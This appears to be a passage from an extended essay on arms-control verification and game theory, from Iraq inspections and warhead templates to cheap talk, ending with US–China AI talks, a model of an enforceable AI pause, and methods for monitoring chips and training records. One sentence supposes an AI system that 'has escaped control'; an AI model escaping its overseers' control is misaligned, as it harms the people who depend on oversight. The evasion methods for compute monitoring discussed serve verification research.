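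Iraq also disliked the terms. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because the monitoring had no end date and Iraq equated inspectors with continued sanctions. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Iraq often delayed inspectors for an hour or two while officials "cleansed" a site, and that American analysts came to treat all such behaviour as proof of hidden weapons. It also reports that Saddam felt the United States must already know the state of his programmes. If he believed that, he had reason to suspect demands for more access had another purpose.

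Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger inspections posed to Iraq's regime was real and that American leaders largely overlooked it. This claim has much better support than their broader conclusion that, without the danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. The broader conclusion is too strong because Iraq would still have had old lies to protect, and a United States that wanted Saddam gone might not have lifted the sanctions.

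### Showing compliance and little else

A method that reveals compliance and nothing else would move two states towards the top row of the table. The INF Treaty is a working example. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time. As a treaty became likely, officials in Washington realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American plants. Critics called the American request the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory.

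The difficult case was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. The United States developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. Inspectors could identify a banned missile while learning little else about a permitted one. The method still caused quarrels, and Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

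Managed access applies the same idea to a whole site. The host may cover equipment, lock away papers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random, provided it finds another way to address their suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows this during short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. In 1984, American intelligence officials and military chiefs opposed a draft of the convention that would have opened all government facilities without such protection. No government requested one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has been tested only in practice exercises.

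Sampling can replace a long visit. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and send the dust to a laboratory, where a few particles can reveal past enrichment. In 2003 inspectors used this method to find highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites where Iran had declared none. In 2015 Iranian staff took the samples at Parchin, a military base, while the IAEA watched by camera. The laboratory found two particles of processed uranium, too few to settle what had happened there. This arrangement protected the base but left the inspectors somewhat less confident in their findings.

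Sealed instruments are meant for inspecting warheads, whose radiation could reveal their design. A detector inside a sealed box measures the radiation, and a light outside turns green or red. British and Norwegian scientists built a prototype and rehearsed a warhead's dismantlement in Norway in 2009, using a harmless radioactive source instead of a weapon. It is harder to get both sides to trust the box, because the host fears that it stores data and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several boxes and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart.

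Another method avoids measuring the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 600 neutrons through to one spot on a detector. The host secretly preloads that spot with 400 counts, and every other spot with whatever number would bring its total to 1,000 for a genuine warhead. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a uniform image and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 700 neutrons through to the first spot, the inspector sees 1,100 counts there instead of 1,000.

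The host could cheat by loading the detector to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two detectors, and the inspector randomly picks one for the item under test and uses the other on a warhead known to be genuine. A host that has matched one detector to a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, or about 97% over five rounds. By 2016, physicists at Princeton had shown that the comparison worked on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, which is still far from testing real warheads under a treaty.

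A third party can also inspect on a rival's behalf and report only whether the state is complying. This would remove the problem if both sides trusted it to be honest and keep secrets. UNSCOM was such a body, and the CIA's use of it shows how that trust can fail. UNSCOM's successor employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, but it worked in Iraq for less than four months before the invasion.

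### Other reasons to refuse

Governments that refuse inspection nearly always cite their security, whatever their real reason. Methods of limited disclosure can help tell the reasons apart.

| Reason for refusal | Response to a method that reveals only compliance | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting secrets | Accepts | Admits inspectors where it has little to hide |
| Wish to cheat | Still refuses | Private plans or hidden stocks |
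| Domestic opposition | Depends on who is in power | Position changes with the leadership |
| Dislike of the terms | Still refuses | Accepts the same inspections when the terms improve |

Some refusals clearly fit the first row. In the 1990s the United States declined to strengthen monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, mainly to protect its own defensive research, according to historians whom Coe and Vaynman cite. By contrast, in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its military secrets.

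Domestic opposition is harder to separate from the protection of secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves disagree over verification only because intrusive inspection is dangerous. If it were not, a government could accept whatever level its hawks demanded. This argument works well for hawks who want more certainty, but not for those who oppose any treaty and demand inspections they expect the other side to refuse. Some American proposals during the Cold War were insincere in this way.

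During the Soviet debate over inspection in 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The secrets were real, but political leaders overruled him because they concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

Vaynman has since offered another account of such moments, in which political upheaval makes a state less certain how its rival will behave. A government that is 90% sure its enemy would cheat will not bother with a treaty. If upheaval lowers that figure to 50%, a treaty may be worth the risk, but only with strict inspection. By 1987 Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy, and scandal and his party's election defeat had weakened Reagan, so each side had reason to revise its view of the other. This account complements the earlier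 theory by explaining why both governments wanted to try inspection, which the scanner had made safer.

Several writers think that explanations based on inspection should start with an earlier question. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says one should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to verify a treaty without espionage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, attributes the Cold War agreements partly to the two superpowers' shared wish to contain challenges to their dominance. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, goes further and dismisses the idea that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

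Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state bent on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and so should prefer a treaty that grants it. But the rival will accept inferiority without a race only if it expects to lose one. Dulles thought in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not sustain an arms race, but Soviet leaders had no reason to agree. When two governments disagree about who would win a race, making inspections safer will not produce a treaty.

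Russia's withdrawal from inspections under New START shows that a state can have more than one of these reasons at once. The inspection procedures had not changed since Russia accepted them, but the war in Ukraine had made the visits more dangerous for Russia, which fits the first row of the table. In February 2023, President Putin said it was absurd for the United States to ask to inspect Russian bases while NATO was helping Ukraine to attack them. He was also protesting against Western support for Ukraine. An offer of less revealing inspections would have been one way to find out which reason mattered more.

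## Making mutual dependence visible and preferences known

Inspectors can count a rival's missiles, but they cannot see what its government wants or how it would respond to a new weapon. A government learns these things mainly by dealing with its rival. It may learn that its own safety depends on the rival's response, so that a weapon meant to protect it could leave it less safe. It may also learn what the rival wants, especially whether the rival would keep to a limit if it expected the same in return.

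According to Jervis, arms control rests on the theory that wars can occur because states fail to realize the cooperation that their interests call for. He uses "realize" to mean both understand and put into practice, and arms controllers hoped that the first would lead to the second. Governments can miss a common interest entirely, as in a 1903 British army memo that Jervis cites about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line, and noted that if both did, each would have spent a good deal for nothing. It recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

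Such an oversight narrows the terms that two states can enforce, because a government that doesn't see what an arms race would do to it underestimates its cost of non-agreement. In the invented case with a response lag of four years, the range depends on what each government believes it would lose:

| Believed yearly loss without a deal | Enforceable values of *z* |
|---|---|
| Both believe 0 | none |
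| State 1 believes 0.5, state 2 believes 0 | 0.324 to 0.341 |
| Both believe 0.5 | 0.324 to 0.676 |

State 1 therefore has a reason to explain the danger to its rival. If it succeeds, the two states can enforce many more deals, including some that are better for state 1.

### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the 1972 treaty

A missile defence can leave the state that builds it worse off, even though it destroys only weapons that someone has already fired. Suppose two states have 100 single-warhead missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would leave the other with 50. If one state also had interceptors that could stop 48 warheads, only two of the other's surviving warheads would get through, and the other could no longer deter an attack. It might respond by putting a second warhead on each missile, so that 100 warheads would survive an attack and 52 would get through. If it then fired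 everything first, 152 warheads would reach the state with the defence, compared with 100 before the defence was built.

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and McNamara warned that the United States would respond with more offensive weapons. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin grew red in the face, pounded the table and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. That September, McNamara told the public that an "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. In the same speech, he announced a small American missile defence against China.

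The Soviet government agreed in June 1968 to discuss limits on defences and offensive missiles together. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks until November 1969. The treaty that followed in May 1972 allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty's preamble adopted McNamara's reasoning that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons.

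It is harder to say whether Soviet leaders had come to believe this. Soviet scientists had heard the argument from American colleagues at unofficial conferences, and some of them made the same case at home. But the US Senate had voted to fund an American defence only days before the Soviet offer of June 1968. Soviet leaders may simply have feared that the Americans would build a better defence than theirs, which would also be consistent with the preamble.

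### Did the arms race follow action and reaction?

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who had supported missile defence, thought McNamara's account of the arms race was wrong. If exaggerated fear drove the United States to build, its forecasts of Soviet forces should have been too high. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had published since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts were too low, and Soviet deployments often exceeded even the top of the predicted range. The Soviet Union had kept building while American spending on strategic forces fell in real terms and the total explosive power of the American arsenal declined.

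His choice of dates and measures favoured his case. Around 1960, just before his forecasts begin, many Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and this fear contributed to a large American build-up. Explosive power is also a poor measure for the 1970s, when the United States was replacing single large warheads with several smaller ones. The number of its strategic warheads roughly doubled in the first half of the decade.

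Those extra warheads are also hard to reconcile with McNamara's argument. American officials had justified them largely as a way to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence, but the United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty had ruled out a large one. Weapons programmes continued whatever the other side did.

Wohlstetter's evidence counts against the idea that arms races spiral automatically, and therefore against the hope that a state could slow its rival by holding back alone. Each country's safety could still have depended on the other's choices. If the Soviet Union would have kept building regardless of American restraint, the United States had more reason to make its restraint conditional on a Soviet limit, as a treaty does.

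Governments also restrain themselves without a treaty when they know they share a danger, such as the risk that a crisis will escalate. Jervis warns that if arms control made crises seem safe, leaders would feel freer to provoke them.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, assured the Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed only at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Acheson knew that American intentions were defensive and assumed that the Soviet Union knew it too. As Jervis explains, a government that makes this assumption will take any objection to its arms as proof that the objector is aggressive. Acheson misjudged what the Soviet Union knew about American intentions, and better intelligence on Soviet forces would not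 have corrected that mistake.

Two governments can make this mistake about each other at the same time. Each may privately prefer joint restraint but still build because it doubts that the other knows this. They lack common knowledge that both prefer restraint. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

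A public statement can create common knowledge even when it tells nobody anything new. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), two of several diners have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but her own, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones wipe their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. At the second, both messy diners wipe their faces, because each infers that the other would have acted at the first ring if she had seen only clean faces. Neither could have inferred that she was messy without the announcement.

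A joint declaration that an arms race would harm both countries can work the same way. Each government may have known this for years, but after the declaration each can also use it to predict what the other will do.

### When a confirmation goes missing

Governments often exchange assurances privately, one message at a time. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that even a very long exchange of this kind can fail to produce the coordination that common knowledge would allow.

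His argument can be put in terms of missiles. Suppose that in ordinary times, which are more likely than not, each state does better by building missiles, whatever the other does. Occasionally conditions change and the two states are in the Stag Hunt, where each wants to limit its missiles if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Only state 1 observes the change. Its computer then automatically sends a message to state 2's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each government then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to build or limit.

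1. If state 2 receives nothing, times are probably ordinary, so it builds.
2. If state 1 sends the first message and hears nothing back, either that message or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. State 1 therefore thinks it more likely than not that state 2 knows nothing and will build. This is far from the two-thirds confidence it needs, so it builds.
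3. If state 2 receives the message, replies and hears no more, its reply was probably the one that got lost. State 1 would then build, by the previous step, so state 2 builds too.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. There is a 90% chance that the first ten all arrive. Both governments then know that an opportunity exists, know that the other knows, and so on for several levels, but both still build.

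The two states would do better with fewer messages. If state 1 could send only one message and state 2 could not reply, state 1 would be 99% sure that the message had arrived and would limit. State 2 would limit on receiving it. Confirmations do harm because each government that sends one cannot be sure that it arrived.

According to *Faulty Communication*, the result holds under more realistic timing and extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows how a mediator can overcome this problem. If the mediator informs both sides separately and messages rarely fail, a government that hears the news can be almost certain that its rival has heard it too. Both can then cooperate without confirming anything to each other.

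Few people reason through dozens of such steps, and officials would probably act after a confirmation or two. In practice, each side has to guess when the other will stop worrying. Two leaders can avoid this problem by signing a text in the same room.

### Why a promise may prove nothing

Two governments may not be able to reassure each other by promising to cooperate, even if they are in the same room and both know the payoffs. *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann 1990) gives the following example, a Stag Hunt with a large penalty for misplaced trust.

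| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating brings A an average of 9*p*. Defecting brings 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Cooperating is better only if *p* is more than 7/8, so A needs to be more than 87.5% sure that B will cooperate.

Suppose B promises to cooperate. B wants A to believe the promise whether or not B plans to keep it, because A's belief raises B's payoff from 0 to 9 if B cooperates and from 7 to 8 if B defects. B would make the promise in either case, so A learns nothing from it about B's plans. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in this game is not self-enforcing, although a player who expected the other to comply would gain nothing by breaking it.

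The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the order of events matters. The objection is compelling if B has already decided to defect before speaking. But if B speaks before deciding, B's best choice is to keep the promise if B thinks A believed it. Farrell and the economist Matthew Rabin call such a message self-committing, because a speaker who expects the listener to believe it has a reason to carry it out. They saw the force of the objection but suspected that players would cooperate anyway.

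Some messages are also credible because nobody would want to send them falsely. When two ships approach each other in a narrow channel, a captain who signals that he will pass on the right gains nothing by lying. A promise not to build missiles is less credible, because a state that plans to build them also wants its rival to hold back and so has reason to make the same promise.

### What people do with such promises

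Which view is right depends on how people behave. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested this on 252 people, mostly students, in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in changing, anonymous pairs and earned about $10 each. In some sessions, one member of each pair first marked their intended choice on a slip of paper. The experiment used three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten, and included a Prisoner's Dilemma for comparison.

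| Conditions | Messages promising cooperation | Choices to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no message | none | 35% | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, choice before message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

A costless promise had a large effect when the sender made it before choosing an action. It had much less effect when the sender chose first, as Farrell had predicted. Cooperation then varied by group. Nearly everyone cooperated in two groups of six, while two others soon stopped cooperating almost entirely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people promised freely and then cheated, so a general reluctance to lie cannot explain the other results.

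With Aumann's own payoffs, senders kept 79 of 89 promises, or 89%, just above the 87.5% a listener needs to justify trusting them. The listeners were right to trust, but would have been wrong if senders had broken a few more promises.

Another experiment's results were closer to Aumann's view. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) concluded in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to cooperate whatever happens. By Charness's account, both players in their experiment sent messages. Messages raised cooperation only from 19% to 42%, and even when both players had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time. In a similar game where a defector gained nothing from the other's cooperation, so a false promise was pointless, the figure was 96%.

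Charness used their payoffs in a Barcelona experiment with a single written message, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the difference. He suggests that the number of messages, the use of computers or the participants may have mattered. The weaker result is probably the better guide for diplomacy, since both sides in a negotiation make promises.

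People may be more honest about what they want than about what they will do. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which players preferred different ways of coordinating, and each privately knew how strong their own preference was. They reported that strength truthfully about 80% of the time. But both players wanted to coordinate, which may not be true of rivals in an arms race.

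### How talks can avert an arms race

The players in the Stag Hunt experiments knew each other's payoffs, but governments usually don't. *Arms Races and Cooperation* gives several reasons, including deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence and misinterpretation of the other side's actions.

A very small doubt about a rival's preferences can start an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), each state knows what new weapons would cost it, in money and in everything else its leaders value, but not what they would cost its rival. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 90. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses 100, and a state that builds alone gains 1 minus its cost.

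A state whose cost of building is below 1 always builds, but only 1.1% of states have costs this low. Any other state would hold back if it were certain that its rival would too. But a 1.1% chance of losing 100 is enough to make a state with a cost of 2 build as a precaution. Now 2.3% of states build, which is enough to make a state with a cost of 3 build as well. After about 25 steps, every state builds, including those with a cost of 90. This happens because each step adds enough states to make those at the next level of cost build too, and it would stop if low costs were rare enough.

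Now let both states announce at the same moment that they are doves or hawks, without being bound by it. Since every state wants its rival to hold back, one might expect them all to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which they do not:

- States with the lowest costs say "dove" and build anyway.
- States with slightly higher costs say "hawk". They build if the other says "dove" and hold back if it also says "hawk".
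- The remaining states, which are the great majority if the gain from building alone is small, say "dove" and build only if the other says "hawk".

The self-declared hawks are honest because they care most about matching their rival's choice, and after saying "hawk" they know exactly what the rival will do. The most aggressive states prefer to call themselves doves, so that they can build weapons against a rival that trusts them. Once the hawks have identified themselves, a gap in the cost of building weapons separates the false doves from the true ones, and the fear cannot spread between the two groups.

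Solving the model's equations for this example, and for smaller gains from building alone, gives the following results.

| Gain from building alone | States that always build | Pairs in which neither builds, without talks | Pairs in which neither builds, with talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.011% | 0% | 93% |

True doves accept some risk, since about 8.5% of rivals in the middle row are false doves. But a state with a cost of 50 loses only about 9 on average, compared with 50 in the arms race that would occur without talks.

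The model allows this outcome but does not predict it, because it has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and builds. Talks also stop helping if the gain from building alone is large, because the game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the test ban of 1963 may have been a bargain between true doves, and that Ronald Reagan was a hawk who could still reach agreements once he felt sure that nobody would exploit the United States. These examples illustrate the types but are weak evidence for the model, because it is easy to label a government a dove or a hawk once the result is known.

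### Gestures that an aggressor would avoid

A state can show more convincingly that it is trustworthy by making a gesture that an untrustworthy state would be afraid to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in his work on trust and reassurance. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

A gesture can show that a state is trustworthy only if it would lower an exploiter's payoff more than the trustworthy state's. In the two tables of missile payoffs, a state with the Stag Hunt payoffs gets 2 if both build and 4 if both limit, so winning its rival's trust is worth 2 to it. A state with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the exploiter, gets 1 if both build and 5 if it alone builds, so trust is worth 4 to it. If the gesture lowers either state's payoff by 1, both will make it, and the rival can't tell them apart. If it lowers either's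 payoff by 3, only the exploiter will make it. If it lowers the exploiter's payoff by 5 and the other state's by 1, only the other state will make it.

Giving up weapons suited to attack comes close to this, since a state that doesn't intend to invade anyone loses little without them. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to land troops and cross rivers under fire. Kydd interprets Gorbachev's concessions in these years as costly signals of this kind, which persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

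The Soviet economy was also in serious trouble, and a government that can no longer afford its army may cut it without becoming any more trustworthy. The withdrawal of the assault units is better evidence of trustworthiness than the total size of the cuts, because a state that only wanted to save money could have kept those units and cut elsewhere. Jervis thinks change inside the Soviet Union did more for arms control in this period than negotiators' ingenuity did. On that view, the gestures worked because they revealed a real change.

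States can also divide one large exchange into a series of smaller ones, as Jervis recommends, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks more. Suppose the states divide the Stag Hunt into ten equal steps. A state that limits at the first step while its rival builds loses 0.2 and then builds too. If the rival limits at every step, the state gains 1.9 over the ten steps. It therefore does better to try if it sees more than about a 10% chance that the rival will cooperate, compared with two-thirds when everything depends on one choice. This works only if the last steps are not worth much more than the first, since otherwise a rival could cooperate until the last steps and then cheat.

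### When talks expose a conflict or hide one

Knowing more about what the other side wants does not always make agreement more likely. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, explains how a negotiation can reveal that a state is ready to fight. Suppose a rival would grant a compromise worth 4 with a probability of 80%, but a full demand worth 10 with a probability of only 10%. A state unwilling to fight expects 3.2 from asking for the compromise and 1 from demanding everything, so it asks for the compromise. A state that values war at 5 would fight rather than accept 4, so it does better by demanding everything, which brings 5.5 on average. A rival that hears the full demand can therefore conclude that refusal means war, but it may still prefer to refuse.

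Jervis regards conflicts of this kind as the main cause of war. He finds it hard to name a war in which both sides, just after it began, would have wanted to return to the previous situation. Arms control cannot resolve rival territorial claims or hostile nationalisms, and seeing them clearly may only confirm that the parties are in Deadlock.

States can also use talks to deceive. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive states pose as doves. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. British leaders knew that they could not easily judge Hitler's strength, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk. Jervis attributes this partly to their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. They expected another insecure state with limited grievances, so they treated an aggressor as if it were that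 kind of state. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were.

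## Agreements between states on AI development

Proposals to limit AI development by treaty usually start with the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, counts the small number of parties and their large shared stake as advantages. But monitoring would be harder than it was for missile silos, because a data centre can switch from serving customers one month to training a forbidden system the next and look the same in satellite images.

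### What an agreement could limit

The most obvious limit is on large training runs, in which a developer uses thousands of specialised chips for months to produce a new AI model. The two governments could ban runs above a certain size, or require safety tests first. They could instead cap computing power, meaning chips and data centres. Inspectors could check a cap more easily, but it would also restrict customer services and safety research, which use the same chips. A ban on capability research, the search for ways to make AI more capable, would be the hardest to monitor, because some of it needs only small experiments.

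Breakout would mean secretly developing a system so capable that the rival could not recover from falling behind. Analysts can estimate how many hidden missiles would disarm a country, but they have no comparable method for AI. The two governments may disagree about how large a lead would be decisive, or whether any lead would be.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced a second exchange for November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in the dialogue.

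UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the second exchange between the US and China on AI to 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expects the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep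 humans in charge of military AI*).

The incident channel could largely enforce itself, because a government whose AI system has escaped control usually gains by telling its rival that the resulting damage was not an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The military understanding is weaker, because a force that lets machines decide may act faster than its enemy, and an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

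Neither arrangement limits AI development. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If each government expects to win the race, the two may be in Deadlock, or each may be waiting for better terms.

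### How much monitoring a pause would need

Gan, an economist, asks how long a pause could last if both governments wanted one. In his model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop work on making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume the paused work. The table lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
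|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race, while a successful breakout wins all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

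- Cooperation brings 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5.
- A successful breakout brings 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.
- A race brings 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0.
- Waiting while the other breaks out brings 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret programme in time restarts its own, and both get the race payoff. The threat to restart is credible because racing yields 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A cheater gains 0.7 if it is not caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. As with other inspections, the chance of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

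The inspectors have to find the programme within what Gan calls the response window. This is the breakout time less the time the other country needs to restart. If they find secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when

*m* = 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but the risk of earlier discovery would be enough to deter a state from starting one.

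Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Moving from a race to a pause raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The countries can therefore sustain the pause only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months in both countries, even during the pause. In his model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A country that complies does not use this capacity to make AI more capable, but a cheater can.

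A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits two years, the gap is the same but its research capacity has quadrupled, so it needs only 5.74 months. The time falls by about half, rather than three quarters, because much of the follower's progress comes from learning the leader's methods, which extra chips do not speed up in the model.

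| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Is the cost below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below the minimum at month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8 and leave it worse off than in a race. The leader's visible lead has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the lead would miss the growing danger.

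How long the pause can last is sensitive to the inputs. If restarting takes two months, the pause can last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling that cost rules out a pause from the start. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and the pause can last until month 25.5.

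None of these inputs is an estimate. Gan says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and that he chose the value for the cost of monitoring as an illustration. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. He also fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because a later breakout will be faster as long as chips accumulate and the gap stays the same.

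Even when a pause is enforceable, racing by both countries remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. The model therefore shows when a pause could last, but does not predict that governments would choose one.

Gan took his timings from a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, but his payoffs also assume less danger than that. A risk that high can make both governments want a pause, yet it also means that a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be a deterrent. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk falls enough for the threat to work, but the countries can then sustain the pause only until month 10.4.

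### Monitoring chips, data centres and training records

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide monitoring into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and that the country is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six methods, and think each could eventually accomplish both tasks alone.

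| Method | What it could detect | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Forbidden work, from logs that the chips keep | Neither side may trust the supplier, and countries may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | Nobody can yet reliably infer from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work |
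| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Developers might fake records, and inspectors need tamper-proof enclosures |
| Programmes for whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | The violator may use only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret programmes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

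The last three methods need little new technology and could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

Inspectors would use training records and power meters together. A developer would store records from each stage of a training run, and inspectors would repeat some stages to see whether they got the same result. Suppose a run has 1,000 stages and the developer has falsified the records for 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat 50 stages at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one false record. If the developer has falsified only one record, the chance is 5%. The meters would show whether the declared runs account for all the electricity the chips used.

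In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also find that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for these methods. But greater access exposes more secrets, the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for military bases.

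The most valuable secret in a data centre is the AI model itself, which is stored as a file of numbers. A thief with a copy and enough chips could run it. To prevent such theft, Baker and colleagues propose analysing the records on a small group of computers that both sides physically guard. Like the sealed box for inspecting warheads, these computers would output only a verdict, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

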